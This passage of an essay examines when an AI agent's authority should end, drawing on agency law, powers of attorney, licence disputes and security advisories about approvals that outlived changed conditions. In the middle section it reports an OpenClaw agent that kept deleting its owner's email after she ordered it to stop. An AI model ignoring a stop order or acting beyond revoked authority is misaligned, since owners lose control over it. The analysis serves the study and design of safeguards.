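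Neither limit depends on whether the user still wants the authorization. A session can end while the user still wants the edits, and a project folder can remain after its owner dies. This hardly matters for a programmer at a desk, who can change the setting the next time a command looks odd, but it matters more for an agent that runs unattended for months.

One-off approvals raise a related problem, since some time may pass between the user's "yes" and the action. Santos-Grueiro looked at what several products check in that interval:

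- LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has a component that puts actions to a human for approval. It matches the answers to the waiting actions by their position in the list. When the action runs, the component does not reread the approval policy or check whether outside conditions have changed.
- OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, runs every waiting action once the user has confirmed, also without rereading either.
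- OpenAI's Agents SDK, another toolkit, looks up the decision when the action runs. It ties that decision to the particular request and to a fingerprint of its details, a short code that changes if the details do.
- Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads when it opens the file.
- The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, doesn't state what a one-time approval covers.

The fingerprint protects only against changes to the request. If Ana had approved an order for a given quantity of paper at £19,500, a fingerprint would catch an attempt to double the quantity. But it would still match if the firm closed and the order stayed the same. With "Always allow", the user also hasn't seen the later requests. Santos-Grueiro would accept such a standing approval only if the system has recorded its scope and can show that this scope covers the full details of each new action.

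### Approvals that survived a change

These weaknesses have led to faults in released products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, the notices in which vendors describe a flaw and its repair. Thirteen are about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, two are about Claude Code, and two are about Cursor, an AI code editor. In 12 cases nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. For example, one product showed the user a command to approve, then ran it with extra details it hadn't shown. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have called it into question.

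| What someone had approved | What changed before the product acted |
|---|---|
| A script | The contents of the script |
| A command | The program that the command's name referred to |
| A working folder | The place that the folder's path led to |
| A connection to an outside tool | The command behind the connection |
| An action, which then waited in a queue | The operator's policy, which became stricter |

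The vendors officially classed four of these five as "time of check to time of use" errors. In the first four rows, the approved thing kept its name but changed in substance, much as Ana's agent might keep paying "the care home" after her brother had moved to another one. Only the last row involves a changed decision. The operator had tightened the rules, but an action already in the queue went ahead under the old ones. Santos-Grueiro also mentions that Jenkins, an older system for building software automatically, at one point rebuilt an approved script after someone had revoked the approval.

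Each vendor's fix checks one fact, usually at execution. That is a sensible repair for the specific flaw, but a check for rewritten scripts would miss a stricter policy, and none of the fixes covers an owner incapacitated by a stroke.

Advisories are good evidence that a failure can happen and of how it happens, since the vendor has admitted the flaw and repaired it. They are nearly useless for estimating how common the failure is, because a flaw gets one advisory whether it affected one user or thousands, and nobody publishes a count of the approvals that worked as intended. OpenClaw's 13 entries might reflect worse engineering or more people looking for bugs. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories, which guards against picking convenient cases. But the rules admit only repaired flaws in which a lasting effect went beyond some approval or policy, and they leave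 out forged approvals and actions that nobody had approved. Santos-Grueiro also excluded four advisories that were open to more than one reading. The experiments on overstepping are the better source for rates, although their tasks are artificial.

### Stolen tokens and a deleted inbox

The best-known incident involving old credentials is the breach of Salesloft Drift in August 2025. Drift is an AI chat agent for marketing that connects to customers' other systems, such as Salesforce databases. Attackers stole the tokens for those connections and used them to copy business contacts and other data. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, reports that the theft exposed more than 700 organisations and that many of the tokens were months old. The connected services accepted the old tokens because they were still valid.

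Kolhe, who leads AI-agent products at the identity-software company Okta, presents the breach as a case of authorization outlasting intent. This is only partly convincing, because a customer that had connected Drift in the spring and was still using it in August still wanted Drift to have access, and had never authorized the thieves. Some of the stolen tokens may have belonged to customers that had stopped using Drift, and those would fit Kolhe's description, but Kolhe doesn't say how many there were. The breach better supports the narrower point that a service that checks only whether a token is valid will accept it from anyone who holds it, however long ago the customer issued it.

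In the other incident, the owner clearly withdrew the agent's authority, but this had no effect until she shut the agent down by hand. In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta reported that an OpenClaw agent had kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. By her account, she had asked it to confirm with her before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to go to the computer it was running on.

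An episode like this can't show how often agents ignore orders to stop, because people whose agents obey have nothing to report. OpenClaw is software that users connect to a model of their choice, and the episode also doesn't show whether the model disregarded the order or the surrounding software failed to deliver it in time. The developers' rules on stopping address how the model responds to an order and can do little about failures in delivering it.

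Her remedy also required her to be well enough to walk to the machine. Someone else could go to the machine for Ana, if they knew which computer or account to look for. But switching off the whole agent to stop the recordings would also stop the payments to the care home.

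## When authority ends in agency law

An agent can lose authority for one task and keep it for another, and it can lose authority without anyone ordering it to stop. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which the principal has given, from apparent authority, which outsiders reasonably believe the agent has because of something the principal said or did. An agent should act only on actual authority. Apparent authority matters mainly to outsiders, because it can make the principal liable for a deal the agent had no right to make.

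### What the agent reasonably believes

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants at the time the agent acts. That belief must rest on what the principal has communicated to the agent. Under Section 2.02 of the Third Restatement, which Open Casebook reprints, actual authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when it decides how to act.

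Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. and wants it in an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although two other services cost $100 and $75. That was probably within the assistant's authority, given the urgency and the lack of instructions. But if the assistant had learned on the way out that the office had closed for the week, the assistant could no longer reasonably think the boss wanted to spend the money.

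In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who led the drafting of the Third Restatement, calls an agent an extension of the principal, whereas fiduciaries such as trustees act as substitutes. An agent in this sense must interpret its instructions in light of what the principal wants now, even if the principal wanted something different when giving them. It also needs a principal who still exists and can give new instructions, which is why the Restatement ties control to someone who can still instruct and dismiss the agent.

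DeMott's example of a missing principal is *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). After California's officials declined to defend a ballot measure on appeal, its sponsors tried to do so as the state's agents. The US Supreme Court ruled that they were not agents, partly because nobody could instruct them and they "answer to no one". From April, nobody can instruct Ana's agent either, although it did begin with a real principal and still has her old instructions.

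### Death, incapacity and expiry

If agency requires a principal who can exercise control, authority should end as soon as she dies or loses capacity, and the common law traditionally held that it did. LibreTexts' *Termination of Agency Relationship* states the strict rule for death, which is that the agency ends even if the other party doesn't know the principal has died. Under that rule, an agent could act in good faith for weeks without authority.

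The American Law Institute softened this rule in the Third Restatement, where the principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. Suppose Ana died on 1 June and her agent found out on 10 July. Payments the agent made between those dates would be authorized under the Restatement but not under the strict rule. From 10 July the agent would have to stop and her executor would take over, even if Ana would certainly have wanted her brother's fees paid.

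When a principal loses capacity, the agent's authority for an act ends only when the agent has notice that she has permanently lost the capacity to do that act, or that a court has found her to lack capacity. News of a stroke is not notice of either, so in May, with some recovery still possible and no court ruling, a human agent could probably go on paying the care home. That is fortunate, because a court that found Ana unable to manage her money could also appoint a guardian, who could act for her from about the time the agent's authority ended.

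The older Restatements gave less guidance on the weeks before a ruling. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* (1983) criticises their main section on incapacity for referring to court findings and "other changes" without making clear which changes would count. English courts have been stricter than the Third Restatement, treating a principal's insanity as ending actual authority even when the agent did not know about it. Ana pays her bills in pounds, so the stricter rule may well apply to her.

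Authority can also expire on a date or at the end of a task, if the parties agreed to that. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), authority with no set term ends after a reasonable time. Ana set no end date for any of her three tasks. A reasonable time for paying the care-home fees is presumably as long as her brother lives there, but it is harder to guess for an annual paper order.

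### Changed circumstances and the paper order

An agent can lose its authority even when the principal is alive and well and has said nothing. Under sections 108 and 109 of the Second Restatement, authority ends or is suspended when the agent learns something that should lead it to infer that the principal would no longer consent. Section 108 covers unforeseen events in general, and section 109 covers changes in value or business conditions. Open Textbooks gives the example of a principal who wants an agent to buy silver, which then doubles in price overnight. The Third Restatement has a single rule to the same effect. Because the test is what the agent *should* conclude, an agent that has the evidence can't keep its authority by failing to consider it.

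A dramatic event does not end an agent's authority if the reason for granting it remains. Chest of Books' *Agency Interests Of State As Affecting Continuance* quotes *Williams v. Paine*, in which an army lieutenant and his wife had signed a power of attorney in 1859 to sell vacant land in Washington. The sale came in late 1864 or early 1865, near the end of the Civil War. The Supreme Court held that war does not automatically revoke every agency and looked at the couple's reasons for selling. They had wanted the money, and the taxes on the land were burdensome.

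The same approach works for Ana's paper. She set a price limit because she foresaw that the price might rise, but she made no provision for closing the firm. If a successor has closed it by January, the agent should conclude that she wouldn't want the paper and that its authority to order has ended, even if the price is £18,000 and nobody has cancelled the order. If the firm is still printing books, the March message is weak evidence against ordering, since Ana presumably meant to keep printing until she closed. The case is harder if the firm is idle because its owner is in hospital. The agent could hardly believe that Ana wants more paper for an idle firm, so it should treat its authority as suspended and ask whoever is looking after the business.

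If the firm is a company, the company is the principal for this order, so Ana's stroke does not in itself affect the agent's authority to buy paper. Unless other law provides otherwise, that authority ends when the company starts a process that will lead to its dissolution.

The March message also bears on the recordings. Although it revoked nothing, the agent might still have to infer from it that she no longer consents. But people often regret a contract and perform it anyway to avoid being sued. A competent human agent would have asked her in March.

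A court's finding of incapacity would end the agent's authority to pay Ana's brother's fees, even though nothing suggests that she changed her mind about him. It would also end the agent's authority to do things she had come to regret. The incapacity rule can therefore override the principal's probable wishes, which the rule on changed circumstances follows.

### Durable powers of attorney

Ana could have avoided this problem by signing a durable power of attorney, a document that gives someone authority to act for her and remains valid if she loses capacity. An ordinary power of attorney used to end when the person who signed it lost capacity, which was when many people most needed it. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia's *Report on the Law of Agency* (1975) describes a power that would survive incapacity as an innovation that reformers in several places had suggested. Such powers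 are now standard. Under the Maine Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*, for example, death ends every power, but incapacity ends only those that are not durable. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model statute that many US states have adopted, makes a power durable unless the document expressly provides otherwise.

An attorney for an incapacitated person can't get new instructions, so the Act requires the attorney to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the attorney actually knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. The power of attorney can't remove this duty.

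The order affects whether an attorney should keep paying the care-home fees. Paying £500 a month for somebody else doesn't benefit Ana financially, so an attorney who considered only her financial interest might stop. An attorney who knows that she has paid the fees every month, and expected to continue, should keep paying if the power covers it. The Act's standard provisions on family maintenance include people whom the principal has customarily supported. English law has a different order. Under a lasting power of attorney, the English equivalent, the attorney must act in Ana's best interests, and her past wishes are one factor to consider.

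The recordings are a harder case under either approach. The attorney may know that Ana regretted the licence, but not whether she expected anyone to break it for her. Without that knowledge, an attorney under the Uniform Act would have to compare the harm of further deliveries with the cost of a dispute with the studio.

An AI agent that had read years of Ana's mail might know more about her expectations than a cousin who visited twice a year, though it could also misread more stray remarks. It could not be her attorney, because the Act requires a person or a legal entity. Ana could appoint her cousin, who could keep the AI agent running and give it instructions. The Third Restatement provides for such appointees by requiring an agent to obey lawful instructions from anyone the principal has designated, as well as from the principal. Developers could copy this rule when they give successors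 a role in their products.

### Powers that the principal cannot revoke

While she was well, Ana could have revoked a durable power at any time, even one labeled irrevocable. Under section 3.10 of the Third Restatement, a principal can end an agent's actual authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, although she may owe damages for breaking it. The gambler who told his agent to ignore him on Saturday nights can therefore dismiss the agent on a Saturday night, provided the gambler still has capacity.

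The main exception is a power given as security, as in the classic U.S. Supreme Court case *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823). In January 1820 Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt and offered his interest in the brig *Nereus*, then at sea, as security. According to Hunt, a lawyer advised them that a power of attorney would protect him as well as a mortgage would, without their having to change the ship's papers. Rousmanier gave Hunt a power to sell three-quarters of the ship and take what he was owed from the proceeds. In March he borrowed another $700 and gave Hunt a similar power over a schooner, the *Industry*. He died insolvent in May, having repaid $200. When the ships returned, Hunt tried to sell Rousmanier's share of them, and his estate's administrators forbade it.

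Chief Justice Marshall's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Rousmanier could not have revoked the power while he lived. If someone binds himself, in return for something of value, not to change his mind, "the law will not permit him to change it". But Rousmanier's death ended the power, because Hunt could use it only in Rousmanier's name and nobody can act in the name of a dead man. The power would have survived only if it had been "coupled with an interest" in the ships themselves, so that Hunt already owned part of what it allowed him to sell. The Court sent the case back to consider whether Hunt deserved relief from the lawyer's mistake, and in 1828 the Supreme Court decided that he did not.

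Hunt would have done better under the Third Restatement. It defines a power given as security as one that protects someone's title or secures the performance of a duty, for the benefit of the holder or a third person. The principal must give it when the duty or title arises, or in return for something of value. The power survives the principal's death if the duty it secures survives, as a debt usually does. It ends when the principal discharges the debt, when using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or when the person it protects gives it up.

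| | If the principal revokes | If she loses capacity | If she dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary authority (Third Restatement) | Ends once the agent has notice | Ends once the agent has notice of a permanent loss or a court finding | Ends once the agent has notice |
| Durable power of attorney | Ends | Continues | Ends |
| Power given as security (Third Restatement) | Continues, unless the parties agreed otherwise | Continues, unless the parties agreed otherwise | Continues if the secured duty does, unless the parties agreed otherwise |

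The holder of a power given as security differs from an ordinary agent, even though the document creating the power looks like any other grant of authority. Hunt was protecting his own loan and wasn't working for Rousmanier or under his control, so the usual reason for letting a principal dismiss an agent didn't apply.

Ana's AI agent differs from Hunt because it works for her and has no stake in the recordings. The studio may have contractual rights under its licence, but those rights don't make her instruction to her own agent irrevocable. The instruction would be irrevocable only if she had given it as security for the studio's rights, and nothing suggests that she did. A developer who wants an agent to disregard its owner's withdrawal should at least be able to name the person the power protects, which in the gambler's case would be only the gambler.

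### Third parties who have not heard

A principal may have to honour what an agent does after the agent's actual authority has ended. Apparent authority lasts until the party dealing with the agent can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorized. In DeMott's phrase, the principal's original consent "continues to lurk" and can bind her to a transaction she would now prefer to avoid.

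In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband had led a tradesman to believe that his wife could buy goods on his credit. He became insane, which ended her actual authority, but she went on buying from the tradesman, who knew nothing of the illness. The husband later recovered and refused to pay. The English Court of Appeal held him liable because he had never corrected the impression he had given.

In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), a firm of solicitors defended a lawsuit for a client without knowing that he had become insane. The Court of Appeal made the solicitors pay the other side's costs themselves, despite their good faith, because by acting in the case they had implicitly promised that they had authority to do so. The decision is hard to reconcile completely with *Drew*, but there the husband himself had given the tradesman a reason to trust his wife, while in *Yonge* the opponent had relied on the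 solicitors' own conduct. Under the Third Restatement's notice rule, the solicitors would have kept their authority until they learned of the client's condition.

The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia thought the principal should usually bear the loss in such cases, even if everyone was innocent, because the principal created the risk by choosing to use an agent and gets most of the benefit. The commission conceded that the argument about benefit is weaker against a paid agent.

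In British Columbia, a principal or successor could also protect land by filing a notice at the land registry that a power of attorney had ended. The registry would then refuse to register any document the attorney signed after the power ended, even if the attorney and the buyer both believed it was still in force. The registry worked much like the services in Santos-Grueiro's experiments that checked an agent's authority before carrying out its request.

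The paper merchant has no such registry to consult. If Ana's agent has ordered paper every January and the merchant hasn't heard about her stroke, the merchant may be able to enforce the next order even though the agent should have known not to place it. Ana's successor needs to tell both the merchant and the agent that the authority has ended.

### Applying the rules to software

The agents in these cases were people, who could agree to act for someone and pay damages if they got it wrong, and software can do neither. Desai and Riedl add that the prospect of a penalty doesn't discipline a program as it would a person, so they look for other ways to achieve agency law's goals. They want developers to build the duty of loyalty into the training that aligns a model with human values. They rely partly on the interfaces between programs to limit an agent's authority. An AI agent can't buy blueberries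 unless the shop's computers accept the order, so the shop can refuse orders that break its rules. They also think developers can require software to report to its principal, with little room to disobey, whereas a human agent can keep quiet.

These controls would help Ana less in May than in March. After the stroke, the agent would report to someone who couldn't respond, and the merchant's computers would still accept its credential.

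*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a way to notify the merchant's computers as well. A registry would link each AI agent to a legally responsible person, and the agent would carry credentials derived from that person's authority. When the authority ended, a control system would send the revocation to the agent and to the organisations it dealt with, whose software would then refuse the agent's requests. Credentials derived from the revoked one, such as those of sub-agents, would also stop working. An organisation that missed the revocation would keep accepting the old credential only until it expired.

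The proposal responds directly to *Drew v Nunn*, where the tradesman won because he had no notice. The parties could agree in their contract that a recorded revocation counts as notice. A merchant that ignored a failed check would also find it hard to argue that its reliance was reasonable. Binding people who had not signed such a contract would require legislation. The design is untested. Its control system could also revoke authority automatically after certain events, such as an agreement expiring or the agent copying itself without registration, but the list doesn't include an owner's stroke. The system could send a court's decision about Ana to the paper merchant within seconds, but somebody would first have to notice that she was ill.

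One objection to applying agency law to AI agents is that software is not an agent in law and nobody can sue it. In *Yonge v Toynbee*, the court could order the solicitors to pay, but an AI agent in their place would have had no money or professional reputation to lose.

Kleinberger (2011), writing about agency law generally, offers a way to answer the objection. Kleinberger thinks "Is X an agent of Y?" is usually a bad question, and that lawyers should ask whether X is an agent for the purposes of a particular consequence. If the consequence is paying damages, an AI agent doesn't qualify, and a court has to look for a person or company. A Canadian tribunal did so after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

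The agent's inability to pay doesn't matter if the consequence is that it should stop. Whether Ana would still want the paper depends on her and her firm, and whether the merchant can hold her to the order depends mostly on what the merchant reasonably believed. *Law at the Speed of AI* reasons similarly about delegation. The rule that limits a human agent's power to appoint sub-agents doesn't govern software, but the reason for it may apply more strongly to a program that can create sub-agents faster than anyone can review them. A program that keeps working after its authority has ended could likewise do more damage than a person before anyone noticed.

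The reply is less convincing where the law depends on the agent's state of mind. A human agent who read Ana's message in March would have notice of her plans, even after forgetting them. An AI agent might have read the message, saved a one-line summary and never opened the file again before ordering the paper in January. Someone would have to decide whether it had notice. Treating everything in its files as known would be hard on the owner, who may not know what is in them, but the opposite rule would reward developers for building agents that forget.

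## Perpetual and irrevocable licences in contract law

Ana was free to revoke her instruction to the agent, but her contract with the studio may still bind her. A licence is permission to do something the grantor could otherwise forbid, such as selling copies of a recording. The licence in her contract is "perpetual" and also "irrevocable", which is a separate term with a different meaning.

### Three meanings of a lasting licence

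A perpetual licence has no end date. An irrevocable licence is one that the grantor can't withdraw just because she has changed her mind. A licence can also be non-terminable for breach, meaning the grantor can't end it even if the licensee breaks the contract. These features can come separately, so a one-year licence can be irrevocable until the year is over.

Lawyers disagree about whether an "irrevocable" licence can be terminated for breach. Contreras (2022), in *Term, Termination and Breach*, a textbook chapter on licensing, reads the word as ruling out termination for any cause, and notes that such licences are relatively rare. They make most sense when the licensee has paid in full and would otherwise risk losing the licence over a minor breach.

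In 1999 Canon paid Nano-Proprietary about $5.6 million for an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence to its display patents. Canon had no right to sublicense the patents, but it later used them in a joint venture with Toshiba, and Nano tried to end the licence. In *Nano-Proprietary, Inc. v. Canon, Inc* (Benavides, 2008), a US appeals court assumed that Canon had committed a serious breach but ruled that Nano still couldn't terminate the licence. Nano could seek other remedies, though it won no damages because it couldn't prove its loss with reasonable certainty. The court acknowledged in a footnote that, under one leading treatise's view, Nano could have terminated for breach despite the licence's wording.

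A "perpetual" licence does not always last forever. In *BMS v AB Agri*, an English case about a "perpetual" software licence, the judge thought the word could mean either "never ending" or "operating without limit of time", and chose the second meaning. William Fry's *when a perpetual licence does not mean what it says* explains that the licence therefore ended when the related support agreement did.

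### The Open Game License dispute

A dispute over Dungeons & Dragons shows why "perpetual" doesn't settle whether a grantor can revoke a licence. Wizards of the Coast's *Open Game License v1.0a* (2000) let other publishers use the game's basic rules under a "perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive license". It did not contain the word "irrevocable", and it would end automatically if a publisher broke its terms and didn't fix the breach within 30 days of becoming aware of it.

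In January 2023 a draft replacement leaked. According to the law blog Property, intangible (2023), the draft described the old version as "no longer an authorized license agreement" and would have charged royalties to large commercial users. Wizards was relying on a clause that let publishers use "any authorized version" of the licence, in effect claiming that it could withdraw authorization.

EFF (2023), a digital-rights group, at first thought that Wizards could probably revoke the licence. It compared "perpetual" to the duration of a magic spell, which the caster might still be able to dismiss early. It changed its view after readers found old statements in which Wizards had treated the licence as a contract with obligations on both sides. EFF now thought that publishers who had accepted the contract by using the material had a good argument that Wizards couldn't take back what it had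 promised them, though Wizards could still withdraw the offer from anyone who hadn't yet accepted. EFF also thought that "authorized" more naturally meant any version Wizards had issued, even one it no longer liked.

No court decided the question. On 19 January Wizards proposed another version, and D&D Beyond's *Starting the OGL 'Playtest'* noted that it "specifically includes the word irrevocable". Works already published under the old licence would stay under it, but new works could not use it. More than 15,000 people answered a survey about the plan, and 89% were dissatisfied with withdrawing the old licence. On 27 January Brink announced in *OGL 1.0a & Creative Commons* that Wizards was leaving the old licence in place. Wizards also released the rules under a Creative Commons licence, which another organisation had written and which Wizards could not alter or revoke.

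The missing word mattered less than whether the publishers had a contract. Ana's licence includes the word, but her successor should still ask what the studio gave in return for it.

### Contracts with no end date

Courts are reluctant to conclude that people bound themselves for ever. In *Warner-Lambert v. John J. Reynolds* (1959), which Contreras reprints, a US court explained that if the parties hadn't thought about an end date, the contract would last for a reasonable time or a party could end it at will. This contract was different because it tied the obligation to an event. In the 1880s the makers of Listerine had agreed to pay the inventor of its formula for every batch they made or sold. They had paid more than $22 million when they asked the court to release them, arguing that the formula was no longer secret. The court refused because they could end the payments themselves by no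 longer making Listerine.

In 1984 the rock band the Butthole Surfers made an oral agreement, with no end date, that Touch and Go Records could sell their recordings in return for half the net profits. In December 1995 the band demanded 80%, and when the label held them to the original deal, they sent a letter terminating it. Touch and Go kept selling the recordings. In *Walthal v. Rusk*, Evans (1999) ruled for a US appeals court that the letter had ended the licence, because Illinois law allows either side to terminate a contract of unspecified length at will.

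Under English law, whether a party can end an indefinite licence depends first on what the parties intended. The architect Zaha Hadid licensed her trade marks to her company under an agreement that would "continue indefinitely" and gave only the licensor a right to end it. In 2024 the company wanted to leave because it thought the royalty was too high. The High Court held that it was bound for ever, but the Court of Appeal reversed this in February 2026. *Court of Appeal rules on implied right to terminate an indefinite licence* (RPC, 2026) explains that a court must decide whether the parties meant the contract to last for ever or only for an unspecified period. If they meant an unspecified period, either side can end it on reasonable notice. In April 2026 the foundation that now holds the trade marks asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal.

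This reasoning probably doesn't free Ana from the licence itself. "Perpetual" suggests a longer commitment than "indefinitely", and "irrevocable" leaves little room for an unwritten right to withdraw. But if the contract also requires her to supply new recordings without stating for how long, a court could more easily find that she may end that duty by giving notice.

### What makes a licence binding

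A person who gives permission and gets nothing in return can usually withdraw it. If they were paid, they often can't withdraw the permission, even if nobody wrote down that the licence was irrevocable.

Kevin Gagnon wrote six computer programs for Asset Marketing Systems, which paid him more than $2 million over four years, including $250,000 for custom software and computer classes. When the company decided to end the relationship, he demanded $1.75 million to let it keep using the programs. Smith (2008), writing for another US appeals court in *Asset Marketing v. Gagnon*, held that the company already had an unlimited licence, implied by the parties' conduct, and that its payment had made the licence irrevocable. If Gagnon could have revoked the licence at any time, the company would have received nothing certain for its money.

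Gagnon said he had never meant to grant such a licence. Smith judged Gagnon's intent by his conduct when he created and delivered the programs, and held that a "belated statement" couldn't undo what that conduct had shown. Ana's March message has even less force against the studio, because she sent it to a friend after signing, and it expressed regret rather than a different understanding of the deal.

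Payment doesn't always make a licence irrevocable. Touch and Go also argued that its share of the profits had done so, and Evans dismissed the argument in a sentence. One way to reconcile the cases is that Asset Marketing had paid for finished programs it expected to keep using, whereas Touch and Go paid only as it sold records. If the studio paid Ana a lump sum for permanent rights, her position is like Gagnon's. If it pays a royalty on each audiobook, she has a better argument for revoking the licence, but she agreed to the word "irrevocable" and the band never did.

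Reliance can also bind a grantor. If Ana had promised the studio free permanent use, and it had then spent £30,000 producing audiobooks, a court might hold her to the promise or make her compensate the studio. Courts do this because her promise led to the spending, and it would be unfair to leave the studio with the loss.

A licence can also be irrevocable because it is attached to property the licensee owns. Someone who buys felled timber on another person's land needs permission to enter and collect it, and the landowner can't defeat the sale by withdrawing that permission. A power given as security is irrevocable for a similar reason. The studio probably can't use this argument, since an ordinary non-exclusive licence protects the licensee from being sued but doesn't make it part-owner of what it uses.

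### Where the law overrides the promise

Some statutes let a person end a licence whatever the contract says. Under section 203 of the US Copyright Act, an author can end a grant of copyright during a five-year window that opens 35 years after the grant. The right applies "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary", so an author can't waive it in the licence. The right doesn't cover works made for hire or grants made by will.

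Section 203 gives authors and their heirs a second chance. Congress reasoned that authors bargain from a weak position, partly because nobody knows what a work is worth until someone has tried to sell it. Evans gives the example of Richard Berry, who sold the publication rights to "Louie, Louie" for $750 in the 1950s, years before another band made it a hit.

An earlier appeals court had treated this protection as a restriction on the licensor, ruling that a licence with no stated term must last at least 35 years. Evans rejected that reading, as did the Eleventh Circuit, another US appeals court, in a case about a jingle writer who had told a radio station to stop playing her work.

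European data protection law lets people withdraw much more quickly. Under Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in its own law, people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Personal data includes recordings of an identifiable person's voice. People have this right because consent is supposed to be a free choice, and under the regulation's preamble, consent isn't free if a person can't withdraw it "without detriment". A studio that demanded heavy damages from someone for withdrawing consent would therefore have trouble arguing that the consent had been valid.

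But Article 7(3) applies only when consent is the legal basis for using the data. The studio may be able to argue that it needs the recordings to perform its contract with Ana, which is a separate legal basis. Withdrawing consent also doesn't make earlier uses unlawful, so last year's audiobook sales wouldn't become a violation.

Newer laws deal with digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of a recognisable person. With enough recordings, a studio could have an imitation of Ana's voice read books she has never seen. California's Assembly Bill 2602, which took effect in January 2025, makes certain replica clauses in contracts for personal or professional services unenforceable. It covers a clause if all three of these conditions hold:

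- the clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person
- it lacks a reasonably specific description of how the other side will use the replica
- neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the law requires.

The law is meant to protect people who sign broad wording without understanding what they are giving up. It sets no maximum term for a licence, so a performer with a lawyer could still grant a clearly described replica licence for life.

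The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further. It would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). The version introduced in 2025 limited a living adult's replica licence to ten years and required a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the uses. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the 2026 version on 18 June, and Siler reported in mid-July that it was going to the full Senate (2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). If Congress enacts the ten-year limit, the licences it covers will last at most ten years, even if they are written as perpetual. A time limit makes sense for replicas because someone who signs today can't predict what the technology will be able to do with her voice in 2046.

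Ana can't count on any of these laws. Under Section 203 she would have to wait decades, and it concerns copyright in recordings, not her voice itself. The American replica laws may not apply to her, since she seems to live in Britain. Data protection law is her most promising option, if the studio relies on her consent.

### Damages as the price of withdrawal

Even without such a statute, a grantor may be able to revoke a licence and pay damages. In *Wood v Leadbitter* (1845), a man with a ticket to the Doncaster races sued after the steward had him removed. The English court held that the steward could revoke the man's permission to be there even if this broke a contract, in which case the man had at most a claim for breach. English courts have since become more willing to make an owner honour a licence.

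How far "irrevocable" prevents withdrawal depends partly on whether the licensee still needs anything from the grantor. Asset Marketing already had Gagnon's programs on its computers, so his attempt to revoke had no effect, and he couldn't have ended the licence by paying damages. If he had promised to write a seventh program and then refused, the company would normally have had to accept damages, because courts rarely order people to perform personal services.

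Damages for breach are meant to put the other side where performance would have put it. The other side must prove its loss, as Nano failed to do, and can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. If the studio could replace Ana's recordings by hiring another narrator for £2,000, it probably couldn't claim much more than that plus its other proven costs. A court can order performance if money would be inadequate, and it can more easily order Ana to send existing files than to record a new reading. Some contracts set the price of leaving in advance. Contreras describes break-up fees, often based on the other side's lost profits, which a party pays to leave the contract without breaching it. European law likewise requires a company that dismisses a commercial sales agent to pay compensation, in the range of a year's earnings, and the parties can't agree to waive this.

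An agent that kept delivering just because the contract contains the word "irrevocable" would take away Ana's choice to stop and pay.

### What the agent should do about Ana's recordings

The studio can probably keep using the recordings it already has, within the terms of the licence, but that permission doesn't in itself oblige Ana to supply new ones. Contreras distinguishes a licence, which is a set of rights, from the licensing agreement around it, which may add other duties. Ana's instruction to send new recordings whenever the studio asked may have given the studio more than her contract required.

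Her agent should therefore look for a delivery clause. If there isn't one, it can hold back new recordings without breaking any promise Ana made. It should do so until a successor decides, since the March message makes it doubtful that she would still want to do the studio favours.

If the contract has a delivery clause, the agent has three main options. It could refuse to deliver, but that would breach the contract on Ana's behalf when she had only expressed regret, and she would have to pay for it. It could deliver only what the contract requires, which avoids a claim but gives the studio recordings that nobody can take back. Or it could refer the request to her successor, who can get legal advice, withdraw her consent if the law allows, and decide whether leaving the contract is worth the cost. The agent works for Ana, so the studio's rights matter to it mainly because she would have to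 pay if it violated them, though it also shouldn't mislead the studio.

It is best to refer the matter when there is time. Suppose the studio asks in May for 40 recordings, but the contract requires ten by the end of June and allows their use only in audiobooks. The agent should send nothing yet, tell the studio that Ana can't confirm new requests for now, and pass the matter to her attorney if she has one. It needn't mention the stroke. If nobody has taken over by the deadline and the studio won't extend it, the agent should send the ten recordings. If the studio wants to use them to train a replica, which the contract doesn't cover, the agent should refuse.

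One objection is that late delivery costs only money, whereas a recording can't be taken back once it is delivered. This is a strong reason to ask for more time, and it would justify missing the deadline if the recordings were unusually private. But ten more ordinary readings would probably do Ana little further harm, because the studio already has similar material.

The case for Ana keeping her promise is that other people have planned around it. The studio may have hired editors and sold audiobooks in advance, as small publishers built businesses on the Open Game License. It may also have paid Ana more because the rights were permanent. If people could cancel such licences whenever they had regrets, buyers would pay less for them, and future sellers who wanted to grant permanent rights could not.

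The case against enforcing the promise in full is that Ana could not have foreseen every use of her voice, and money can usually make up for the studio's losses. The studio has also relied on the promise more for the audiobooks it has already made than for recordings it hasn't yet received. Her successor could therefore negotiate, perhaps by offering to leave the existing audiobooks on sale and to pay the studio to give up its claim to anything new.

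## Wills, trusts and software that runs on after its owner dies

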